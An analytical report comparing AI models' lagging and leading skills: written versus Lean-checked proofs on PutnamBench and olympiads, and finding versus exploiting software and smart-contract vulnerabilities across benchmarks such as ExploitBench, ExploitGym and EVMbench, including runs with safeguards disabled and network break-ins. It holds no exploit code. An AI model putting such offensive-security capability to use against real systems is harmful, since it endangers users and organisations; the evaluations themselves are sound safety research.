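For *The Open Proof Corpus*, human judges marked written proofs of 114 PutnamBench problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro proved almost 83% of them, while the best model that wrote in Lean, Goedel-Prover-V2, scored below 19% on the benchmark. That comparison comes from a revision of the paper later than June 2025. Wizwand's *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench September 2025*, a page that collects results, lists Goedel-Prover-V2 at 13%. The difference between its two scores hardly matters given the later results in the table, which combines Wizwand's figures with those of Logical Intelligence, the company that makes the Aleph prover.

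| Date | System | Problems solved in Lean | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Goedel-Prover-V2 | 86 | 13% |
| July 2025 | Seed-Prover | 331 | 50% |
| September 2025 | Hilbert | 462 of 660 | 70% |
| 30 November 2025 | Aleph | 500 of 660 | 76% |
| 19 December 2025 | Seed-Prover 1.5 | 580 | 88% |
| 22 December 2025 | Aleph | 637 of 672 | 95% |
| 6 January 2026 | Aleph | 668 of 672 | 99% |
| 25 August 2026 | Aleph | 672 of 672 | 100% |

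Machine-checked proofs passed Gemini's 83% in December 2025. The lag at that level was about nine months from the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, or six months from the first version of the corpus. Both estimates depend on the 114 problems being about as hard as the rest.

Higher spending accounts for some of the speed. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2025) reports that Aleph solved 500 problems in November with a limit of $100 per problem. For the next run, Logical Intelligence raised the limit to $300 on the unsolved problems and used more expensive models, which added 137 solutions. A limit of $1,000 added 31 more, and the last four problems took at most another $500 each. Aleph's rise from 76% to 99% in five weeks therefore came largely from higher spending, and a forecaster who fitted a curve to it would have been extrapolating that increase in spending.

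According to Logical Intelligence, by August 2026 Aleph had found 28 Lean statements in the benchmark that did not match the English originals, and the benchmark's makers accepted all the corrections. Those statements were 4% of the total, so if none of the faulty versions was provable, the highest possible score before the corrections was about 96%.

Most Putnam problems have been public for years, often with solutions, so models may have seen the ideas in training. The contest of 6 December 2025 avoided this difficulty. Axiom's prover solved eight of the twelve problems in Lean within the exam time and the other four over the following days. The best written submission from MathArena got 86% from the official jury. On those twelve problems, the machine-checked proofs were no longer behind the written ones, although the systems differed and Axiom's had more time than a contestant would.

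### The forecasts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a large forecasting tournament that included the question of whether an AI would win gold at the IMO by 2025. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier contests, gave this a 2.3% chance, and specialists in the tournament's subjects gave it 8.6%. Earlier that year Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagreed about how abruptly AI would progress, had published estimates for the four olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance of gold below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

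Gold came at the last of those four olympiads. One result can't show that Christiano's 8% estimate was unreasonable, but it favours Yudkowsky's estimate over Christiano's by at least two to one, and the specialists' over the superforecasters' by almost four to one.

These forecasts predicted whether a single skill would reach a fixed bar by a deadline. They included no lag or interval, and it was unclear which skill counted. Christiano and Yudkowsky referred to the conditions of the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed competition that required proofs in Lean, but Deep Think wrote its proofs in English. With a lag of several months between the two skills, the required proof format could have decided the outcome.

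The researchers who measured the skills mostly made qualitative predictions. The PutnamBench paper said in 2024 that progress would need "significant breakthroughs" in planning proofs and in using existing libraries of theorems. It gave no date, and whether Hilbert or Aleph counts as a breakthrough is debatable. Petrov and colleagues concluded in 2025 that models were "still far from capable" of rigorous olympiad-level reasoning, but models reached gold-medal level within months of the group's first results. Balunovic and colleagues did name a year, but only for the leading skill. They expected final-answer contests to become saturated "possibly as early as 2026", and by spring 2026 GPT-5.5 was scoring 97% on two of them.

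So none of these forecasts was about a lag, though someone could have made one for PutnamBench in September 2025. A straight line in log-odds through Seed-Prover's 50% at the end of July and Hilbert's 70% in late September reaches 83% in mid-November, about a month before the actual date. That is a good result for such a crude method, but it comes from hindsight. A line also fits any two points exactly, so the fit gives no uncertainty interval, and the next points on the curve depended on how much Logical Intelligence chose to spend.

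### Why the lags were short

One explanation for the poor proofs is that developers had trained models by rewarding final answers that a program could extract from a marked box. Petrov and colleagues found traces of this training in the proofs. On one problem, a model called QwQ correctly worked out that every even number satisfied the condition, but then put only the number 2 in a box as its answer. If models wrote poor proofs because nobody had rewarded good ones, rewarding proofs could improve them quickly. Lean makes proofs easy to reward because its checker can mark millions of attempts without a human.

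The evidence for this is only circumstantial. By the IMO of July 2025, Balunovic and colleagues saw fewer boxed proofs and similar errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 gave equally good answers but very different proofs, which also suggests that training matters. But none of these studies changed the training while keeping the model fixed. Written proofs also improved from about 25% to 95% in a year with no perfect checker to learn from, so automatic checking can't be the only cause.

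Specialised systems explain more of the second lag. Hilbert combines a general model that reasons in English with a smaller one that writes Lean. It solved 462 problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the general model and 88 with the open model gpt-oss-120b. Logical Intelligence paired Aleph, also a scaffold, with the general model GPT-5.2 for its near-complete run. Aleph splits a theorem into smaller claims, has the model attempt each one, checks the attempts in Lean and revises the plan when some fail. It averaged 2,538 checks per proof over the whole benchmark.

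The wide gap in *The Open Proof Corpus* therefore came partly from comparing a powerful general model writing English with a much smaller specialist model writing Lean. It closed when developers used powerful general models for Lean too. General models already had much of the mathematical ability in March 2025, and the scaffolds that let them express it in Lean arrived over the following nine months. A trend fitted to the scores of stand-alone Lean models would not have predicted this.

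Specialised systems also reached olympiad gold sooner. Deep Think reached it while GPT-5, with 32 attempts per problem, was below bronze. That advantage had gone a year later, when the software company Cline ran eight models on the 2026 IMO and had the proofs graded blind. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model with downloadable weights, scored 30 points when gold required 29. The lag to gold was therefore four months if the forecast was about the best system anywhere, and more than a year if it was about a model that anyone can run.

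### Research mathematics in late 2026

On harder problems the gap is wide again. MathArena has retired its contests and now takes its questions from new research papers. GPT-6.1 Sol gave the right final answer 91.5% of the time on the September 2026 questions, while the best score for proving research theorems in Lean was 47.2%, by Claude Opus 5.5. The two sets contain different problems, and the Lean set is more selective. Its reviewers kept only theorems whose proofs they thought a model could reasonably formalise, because scores were close to zero without that filter.

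Specialised provers still had an advantage on such theorems in May 2026. Aleph proved 14 out of 41, according to Logical Intelligence, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 proved seven each. If checkable training data were enough to close the gap, it should have closed here too, since Lean checks research proofs as reliably as contest proofs. Part of the difficulty may be that research results depend on definitions and earlier theorems that nobody has yet put into Lean.

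Written proofs at this level are hard to score. In a 2026 test on research problems, paid experts met for two days to grade AI proofs and counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and easy to repair. Scientific American reported that some answers were borderline, so the totals were slightly uncertain.

Models now report their failures more often, which makes their written proofs more useful. They said they could not solve the problem in only 114 of the more than 1,700 incorrect solutions in *The Open Proof Corpus*. In August 2026 MathArena asked GPT-6 Astra to prove statements that recent papers had shown to be false. It never claimed success in 168 attempts, calling the statement false in 77 and saying it could not prove it in the other 91.

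Some final-answer questions now come from papers that have just settled an open problem. These made up 25 of the 57 questions in the August 2026 edition, and the models had no internet access to look up the results. *Beyond Benchmarks* gives GPT-6.1 Sol a score of 96.5% on that edition, which means it missed about two questions and must have answered at least 23 of the 25 correctly. In the following month's Lean test, the same model proved 19 of 53 theorems.

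## Finding browser vulnerabilities and exploiting them

In computer security, models could often find a flaw without being able to use it, much as they could often reach a right answer in mathematics without being able to prove it. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its makers meant to prevent, such as reading private files. An *exploit* is the code that uses the flaw. But in tests on smart contracts, which are programs that hold money on a blockchain, models have been better at exploiting flaws than at finding them.

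As a further defence, browsers run each website's code in a *sandbox*, a sealed-off area, so that a flaw there doesn't expose the rest of the computer. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), one serious flaw is usually not enough to compromise its Firefox browser, because attackers generally need another to get out of the sandbox. Mozilla rates flaws by symptoms such as certain kinds of crash, and generally doesn't write exploits to check whether they can be exploited. A "found" vulnerability is therefore one that might be exploitable, and some never will be.

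### Two exploits in March, 181 in April

Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in February 2026, and Anthropic published the results in March. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, which is almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in 2025. Anthropic then gave the model the vulnerabilities it had reported and asked for exploits that could read and write a file on the target machine. The model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and both exploits worked only in a test environment without the sandbox. The whole test cost about $4,000.

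Anthropic forecast that the gap was unlikely to "last very long", based on the current rate of progress. It gave no date or interval and did not define when the gap would count as closed.

The next result came about a month later, on 7 April. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic's new model had written 181 working exploits for the same Firefox material and gained partial control in 29 more attempts. They described a month of testing, which must have begun around the time of the forecast, so Anthropic may have had early results that outsiders couldn't see.

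According to the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks, Anthropic sorted the crashes into 50 groups and ran five attempts from each, or 250 in all. Mythos Preview wrote a complete exploit in 72.4% of attempts, compared with 0.8% for Opus 4.6. The test again left out the sandbox.

The model could survey the crashes and choose which flaw to develop, and almost every successful attempt used the same two bugs, whichever group it had started from. The 250 attempts were therefore not separate problems. Anthropic also ran the test without those two bugs, and Mythos Preview still gained at least partial control in 85% of attempts, but that figure doesn't measure how often it wrote a complete exploit.

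Mythos Preview could exploit four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably. Mythos Preview also had about ninety times as many successful attempts, but that increase mostly reflects how reliably it could repeat a success. The fourfold increase in bugs better indicates how many different flaws it could exploit, though it is based on very few bugs.

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) provides a check that doesn't depend on those two bugs. Models received 18 recent security fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs websites' programs. They first had to work out each flaw from its fix and make the old version crash, then turn the crash into an exploit. A second test used 21 fixes for the core of Windows, and the models didn't have its source code.

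| Model | Firefox flaws crashed | Firefox flaws exploited | Windows flaws crashed | Windows flaws exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 14 of 18 | 8 of 18 | 18 of 21 | 8 of 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 of 18 | 2 of 18 | 15 of 21 | 0 of 21 |

Mythos Preview exploited eight times as many of the Firefox flaws as Opus 4.6, which exploited one. Both stages used the same flaws, so the gap between them can be measured in percentage points. It was 50 points for Opus 4.8 and 33 for Mythos Preview, or 2.5 and 1.5 in log-odds. The gap was smaller for the stronger model on both scales, but still large. These figures are only a rough guide to the gap between finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them, because causing a crash when the fix is available is easier than finding an unknown flaw.

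### How far the models got

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divided the work into 16 capabilities in five tiers, because counting only complete exploits hides how close a model came. It tested nine models on 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and Edge. For each flaw, a model received the fix and had three runs of up to 300 turns. The table counts the flaws on which each model reached each stage in at least one run.

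| Model | Reached the flawed code | Triggered the flaw | Gained some control inside V8's sandbox | Gained control outside it | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

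V8's sandbox walls off part of the engine's memory. It sits inside the browser's outer sandbox, which was not part of the test, so *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) compares reaching the top tier to taking over one browser tab. The paper counts 21 flaws for Mythos Preview instead of 18 because it includes a second set of runs, in which the software prompted the model to keep going or wrap up. GPT-5.5 also produced one complete exploit in a further set of runs that used OpenAI's own coding tool.

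The stages help explain why the ability to exploit vulnerabilities seemed to appear so suddenly. An exploit needs several steps in a row to succeed. A model that succeeds at each of four steps half the time completes 6% of exploits, while one that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes 41%. A moderate improvement at every step can therefore look like a new ability when only completed exploits are counted.

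Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.7 at every step after the first. It triggered 37 flaws and gained some control on 35 of them, while Opus 4.7 triggered 24 and gained some control on 12. The largest difference was at the inner sandbox, which Mythos Preview got past on 21 of those 35 flaws and Opus 4.7 on none of its 12. If Opus 4.7 had matched Mythos Preview's success rate from the inner sandbox onward, it would have completed about six exploits, a third of Mythos Preview's 18. The other two thirds of Mythos Preview's exploits came from doing better at the earlier steps.

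A forecaster with these tiers could have watched models approach the sandbox before any got past it. But *ExploitBench* came out in May, after the jump. The models it tested also had different budgets, despite having the same number of turns. An average run cost $204 for Mythos Preview and $30 for Opus 4.7.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers far more software, with 898 past vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel (the core of that operating system). For each flaw, the models received an input that already triggered it, so the test measures exploiting separately from finding. They had two hours per flaw, with standard defences switched off. The researchers then repeated the successful cases with the defences on.

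| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total | Successful with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

Mythos Preview exploited ten times as many flaws as Opus 4.6 but only three times as many as GPT-5.4, which was already available in March. The Firefox comparison makes the jump look larger than it was for the field because Anthropic's previous model was not the best at exploiting flaws. Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6, often because it stopped early after judging a flaw to be unexploitable, so a line through the scores of Anthropic's two public Opus models would have sloped downwards.

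The totals count only exploits of the flaw that the researchers had supplied. Models sometimes found and exploited a different flaw. Including those cases, Mythos Preview succeeded 226 times and GPT-5.5 210 times. In runs of up to six hours, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still adding exploits well after the second hour.

The benchmark's makers told Epoch AI that perhaps 60% to 70% of the flaws let an attacker run code, so no model could score 100%. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws, which is 17% of the whole set but about 27% of the estimated number of exploitable flaws.

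### What a trend would have predicted

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to exploit vulnerabilities, into a single index. Scores had risen roughly linearly since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

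Extending the trend line would have predicted a model as capable as Mythos Preview in about November 2026, with an interval from July 2026 to May 2027. The model actually arrived in April 2026. The forecast would have correctly predicted a large improvement but placed it more than half a year too late, which is a large error when the warning came only a month before the event.

Even this test relies on hindsight, because much of the measured jump comes from benchmarks that did not exist in March, including *ExploitBench* and *ExploitGym*. Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on some of the older benchmarks, so a forecaster using only those would have seen a smaller jump.

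Before the jump, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had estimated how fast models were improving at security tasks. It tracks their *time horizon*, which is the length of task they can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. In a year, the time horizon would grow 2.8-fold at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second.

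Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). AISI had checked its February estimate by leaving out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. No single past model therefore determined the trend, but the check couldn't test whether the next model would follow it.

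AISI warned that its curve was not a prediction, and its tests were becoming too easy to measure further progress. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI also limited how much text a model could process per task. Without that limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

Neither trend shows when exploiting will catch up with finding, and nobody could have calculated a date in March. The crossing formula needs a current level and a slope for each skill, and both were missing for finding because Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code. The closest common substitute is CyberGym, where a model must trigger a known flaw from a description of it. Opus 4.6 scored 67% and Mythos Preview 83%, but Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated too.

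Forecasting when models would reach a fixed threshold, such as exploiting half of a given set of Firefox flaws, would have required data only on the lagging skill. But only one earlier score was available, about 1%, and a single point is not enough to fit a curve.

An internal Anthropic test came closer to measuring both skills. It runs each model once on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, where the model has to find the flaws itself, and grades the worst crash on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 caused between 150 and 175 crashes at the lowest step, about 100 at the next and one at the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest steps, so finding had roughly doubled, and it took full control of ten programs, compared with none for Opus 4.6. A published series of such results, going back several models, would have been the right material for a forecast.

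### Did finding improve as well?

In April 2026, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reported that the latest Firefox release fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 had found about a twelfth as many. If the leading skill, finding vulnerabilities, had really improved twelvefold, it would have improved almost as fast as the lagging skill, exploiting them.

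The count is poor evidence of that, because the search had changed too. Mozilla attributes its results to more capable models and much better techniques for using them. After Anthropic's first reports, Mozilla built its own system for running many searches at once and discarding false alarms. That system found serious flaws even with Opus 4.6.

Epoch AI's count of serious vulnerabilities at 21 organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. Spending had also risen. Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in credits through Project Glasswing, its programme for giving defenders access to Mythos Preview. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for an equally large search.

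Sceptics have more direct evidence. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited code library, had reportedly already run several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview then found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was better at finding issues than the earlier tools. AISLE, a security startup, claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview.

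AISLE's result is the weaker of the two, since recognising a flaw that has already been found is easier than searching a whole program for it. The curl result comes from a real search, but earlier tools may have left little to find in that library. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lies more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws are serious. Part of that advantage comes from the lagging skill, writing exploits, because a model can use a working exploit to confirm that a flaw is real.

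None of this casts doubt on the improvement in exploiting vulnerabilities. If the sceptics are right about finding, the gap narrowed because exploiting improved while finding changed little.

Another objection, this one about exploiting, is that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks and its release caused no disaster. The Decoder, a news site, reported that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's hardest set of short tasks, slightly ahead of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI replies that some of these comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview and that others used tests close to saturation. *ExploitBench* supports this reply, since GPT-5.5 got outside V8's sandbox on two flaws and Mythos Preview on 21. On *ExploitGym* the two models are much closer.

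### The forecast of wide availability

Anthropic's second forecast did have dates. On 22 May 2026, Cheng and colleagues wrote that they expected "Mythos-level models" to be widely available "in the next 6-12 months", or between late November 2026 and late May 2027. They gave no probability for this range and didn't name a test for whether a model is Mythos-level.

One possible test is CyScenarioBench, in which a model has to carry out a simulated attack from start to finish. Mythos Preview scored 29.2%. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by Irregular, the security company that developed the benchmark, reports 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released to the public by that autumn. By this measure, the ability arrived slightly before the forecast window opened.

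The public may not be able to use everything a released model can do, because the companies switch off their safeguards for tests like these. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's default filters back on, the filters blocked every attempt by GPT-5.5 to write an exploit, 88% of them before the model had used any tools.

Under a stricter reading, "widely available" would mean a model with downloadable weights, which people can run without the developer's filters. In July 2026 AISI found that recent open models performed about as well on security tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The lag had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If the shorter lag had persisted, an open model would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. With the longer lag, it would have done so between October 2026 and February 2027.

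AISI cautioned that its result covered progress only up to February, so it did not predict whether open models would match the latest jumps. AISI and its American counterpart also jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July and found that it trailed the leading American closed models. As of early December 2026, the forecast has come true slightly early for models behind safeguards. It has not yet come true for unrestricted models, for which the deadline is May 2027.

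### Whole networks in December 2026

AISI also tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks that a model has to break into without help. The easier of its first two ranges, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended network. In the spring, a later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results for Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports 12 successful runs for GPT-6.2 Astra, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

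The models had advantages that an attacker on a real network might lack. AISI had disabled their safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave them a head start. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

A model has to find weaknesses and exploit them in the same run to get through Zero Energy. A failure doesn't show which skill was missing, so the range can't measure the gap between them. Its scores would also have been a poor basis for a trend, because GPT-5.6 Sol got zero despite scoring nearly as well as Mythos Preview on CyScenarioBench, and the next models tested got 100%.

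## Smart contracts, where exploiting came before finding

Around the time Claude Opus 4.6 was finding many more flaws in Firefox than it could exploit, it scored higher at exploiting flaws in smart contracts than at finding them. A smart contract is a program stored at a fixed address on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers. It can pay out the money it holds when someone sends a transaction that calls one of its functions. Exchanges and lending markets that run on smart contracts hold billions of dollars, and a flaw can let an attacker withdraw other people's money, usually immediately and permanently.

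Smart contracts suit AI testing because a successful theft is easy to recognise. Researchers can set up a private blockchain, let a model attack a contract on it and check whether the money has moved. The same transactions always give the same result, so a grading program can replay them.

### Three tasks with different sets of flaws

OpenAI and the crypto investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, a test of three security skills, in February 2026. The flaws it uses come from 40 security audits, mostly open competitions in which human auditors race to find problems. The table shows the best scores at launch and the number of flaws in each task. The flaw counts come from Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security*. An *agent* is a model with tools that let it act over many steps.

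| Task | What the agent has to do | Flaws | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Write a report describing the known flaws | 120 | 45.6% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Patch | Change the code so that attacks fail and ordinary tests still pass | 45 | 41.5% | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Exploit | Drain money from contracts on a private blockchain | 24 | 72.2% | GPT-5.3-Codex |

In the detection task, another AI model compares the report with the auditors' list. False alarms don't lower the score, and real flaws that the auditors missed don't raise it.

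Exploiting had improved quickly. GPT-5, released six months earlier, scored 31.9%, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench to test AI agents on smart contracts*. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) now gives slightly different figures, with 117 flaws and exploit scores of 71.0% and 33.3%, without explaining the change.

### Why exploiting scored higher

Agents in the exploit task had to find the flaw before they could use it, so detection should score at least as high as exploitation if both tasks used the same flaws and agents tried equally hard at both. The higher exploitation scores must therefore come from differences between the tasks.

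OpenAI attributes the gap to the difference in goals. An agent trying to steal money can check the balance after each attempt and continue until the money is gone, but an agent writing an audit report has no such signal that it is finished. Some agents stopped auditing after finding a single flaw.

Stopping early lowers an agent's score more on detection than on exploitation because each detection task has more flaws. The 120 detection flaws are spread over 40 audits, an average of three each, while the 24 exploit flaws are spread over 16 tasks, an average of 1.5 each. An agent that found or exploited exactly one flaw per task would score 33% on detection and 67% on exploitation. That 34-point difference is larger than the actual 27-point gap between the best scores, although real agents did not behave so uniformly. The 24 exploit flaws may also have been easier to spot than the rest.

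To test how much the difficulty of finding flaws limited agents, the benchmark's makers gave them hints. Patching rose from 39% to 94% and exploiting from 63% to 96%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, separate the hints by strength, with slightly different figures. When told which mechanism was broken, GPT-5.2 patched 90.2% of the flaws, but its exploit score rose only from 62.5% to 76.4%. The exploit score reached 95.8% after further hints about the grading.

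Without hints, exploiting led patching by about 24 points, but patching led by about 14 once agents knew what was broken. The makers concluded that discovery was "the primary bottleneck". That fits the patching results well but the exploitation results less well, since agents that knew the broken mechanism still missed almost a quarter of the exploitation score.

### The March re-evaluation

Peng and colleagues repeated the detection task with 26 combinations of model, scaffold and reasoning effort, up from 14 in the original study, and ran 15 of them on the exploit task too. The best detection score hardly changed, at 47.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. But GPT-5.3-Codex, which had scored 72.2% on the exploit task at launch, now scored between 41% and 50%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest exploit score, at 61.1%.

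Such swings are less surprising with only 24 flaws, each worth four points. The researchers also ran most combinations only once and reached the models through an intermediary service, which may not have delivered exactly the same models. Exploitation scores were still higher than detection scores in 11 of the 15 combinations. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one exception, with 35% on detection and 32% on exploitation. In five of six comparisons that changed only the scaffold, an open-source scaffold beat the model developer's own, by up to five points.

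The researchers then collected 22 real attacks from after mid-February 2026, too recent for any of the models to have seen in training. Here the order reversed, and models did better at finding flaws than exploiting them. Claude Opus 4.6 detected 13 of the 20 flaws it was graded on, or 65%. Five agents had six hours per contract to carry out a profitable attack, and none succeeded in 110 attempts. They often gave up after failed transactions or could not put together the necessary sequence of loans, approvals and trades.

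Peng and colleagues say this directly contradicts the claim that discovery is the bottleneck. The result does show that an agent can recognise a flaw and still be unable to exploit it. But the new test changed several things at once, removing any help from memorised audit reports, replacing a clean private blockchain with a copy of a real one and requiring a net profit.

The later *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also used copies of real blockchains, and measured the agent's profit as a share of the original attacker's. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 37.4%, so a realistic blockchain alone does not explain its zero in the re-evaluation. In this benchmark, the model was told which function was faulty and what type of flaw it had, and a tool calculated its profit after each attempt. The attacks also dated from 2020 onwards, so the model's training data may have included descriptions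 of some of them. Either the extra help or prior exposure to the attacks could explain the difference.

### Errors in the answer key

The security company OpenZeppelin (2026) checked some of the newest EVMbench entries and rejected at least four flaws that the benchmark lists as serious. According to one entry, a subtraction can go below zero and wrap round to a huge number, letting an attacker drain deposits. The attack fails because the contract uses a version of the Solidity programming language that cancels the transaction when this happens. An auditor who correctly left this entry out of a report would lose a point.

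OpenZeppelin sells audits and is developing its own AI tools, but anyone can check these objections against the code. Four bad entries out of 120 would lower a perfect auditor's score by 3.3 points. That could change the ranking of closely matched models, but it explains little of the 27-point gap between detecting and exploiting.

Its other objection is that models had probably seen many of the audit reports in training. About 36 of the 40 audits date from before August 2025. Memorising the reports could raise scores for both skills, so it does not obviously explain why models scored higher on exploiting.

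### Detection passes the exploit score

EVMbench launched without a dated forecast of when detection would catch up. In Paradigm's announcement, *EVMbench*, Yukseloglu (2026) predicted only that agents would do "a growing portion of audits", with no date or number.

Detection soon passed the exploit score from the launch, but only with the help of written auditing instructions. Gao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing*, tested newer models on the same 120 flaws. GPT-5.5, released in late April, detected 65.8% of them on its own and 80.8% when it could consult a library of 83 sets of instructions. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in early February, had scored 72.2% on exploitation. Measured by release date, detection with instructions therefore reached that level less than three months after exploitation.

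The instructions are part of the scaffold, and they helped only a model that used them. GPT-5.5 opened some of them in all 40 audits. Claude Opus 4.8 opened none, yet its score went from 51.7% to 53.3%, which indicates how much scores vary between runs. Even with the instructions, only a third of the problems GPT-5.5 reported matched a known flaw. The rest were false alarms or real flaws missing from the list of known flaws.

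Gao and colleagues did not measure exploitation, so we don't know whether the two skills have reached parity. GPT-5.5 may well exploit more than 80.8% of the 24 flaws.

### Other meanings of finding

The way two skills are defined can greatly affect the gap between their scores. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), an older benchmark, used 40 flaws in ordinary software for which companies had paid rewards. To "detect" a flaw, an agent had to find one unaided and submit a working exploit. The grader ran that exploit on the original program and on repaired versions, and counted it if a repair stopped it. In the "exploit" task, the agent started with the full report from the person who had discovered the flaw.

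The best detection score was 12.5% and the best exploit score was 67.5%. Both tasks end with a working exploit and differ mainly in how much the agent knows at the start, so exploiting was almost certain to score higher. Zhang and colleagues treated the tasks as two ends of a scale, with two steps between them. At the first step agents learned the type of flaw, and at the second they also learned the report's title.

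OpenAI's o3 model was either much better at patching than exploiting or slightly worse, depending on the scaffold. In OpenAI's own coding tool, it patched 90% of the flaws and exploited 47.5%. In the researchers' simpler scaffold, it patched 35% and exploited 37.5%.

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) defines finding a flaw as producing an input that crashes the program. Its 920 flaws come from 139 open-source projects. In the full task, an agent gets only the code and has to cause a crash, then repair the flaw without breaking the program's tests. A separate patching task supplies the original crash. None of the tasks counts as exploiting a flaw, because a crash does not give an attacker control.

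GPT-5.4 caused a crash in 67.9% of cases and completed the whole task in 65.9%. Its repair also stopped the original crash in only 22.2% of cases, because it had often found a different flaw. The score for finding is therefore about three times as high when any flaw counts as when only the intended one does. GPT-5.4 repaired 87.1% of flaws when it was given the crash, but about 97% of those it had found itself, probably because the flaws it could find were easier to repair.

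Claude Opus 4.6 also caused crashes more often when it could spend more, in 39.7% of cases with a limit of $10 per task and 66.3% without the limit. Memorisation seems to matter less here than critics of EVMbench feared, since the older Opus 4.5 completed 19.4% of tasks on flaws disclosed before its training data ended and 18.8% of tasks on later ones.

| Test | What counts as finding | What the agent knows before exploiting | Best finding | Best exploiting |
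|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVMbench at launch | A report describing the known flaw | The code | 45.6% | 72.2% |
| The 22 recent attacks | A report describing the known flaw | The code and the blockchain's state | 65% | 0% |
| *CyberChainBench* | Naming the faulty function and type of flaw | The faulty function and type of flaw | 37.5% | 43.7% |
| *BountyBench* | A working exploit | The full report | 12.5% | 67.5% |
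| *CyberGym-E2E* | An input that causes any crash | No exploit task | 67.9% | Not tested |

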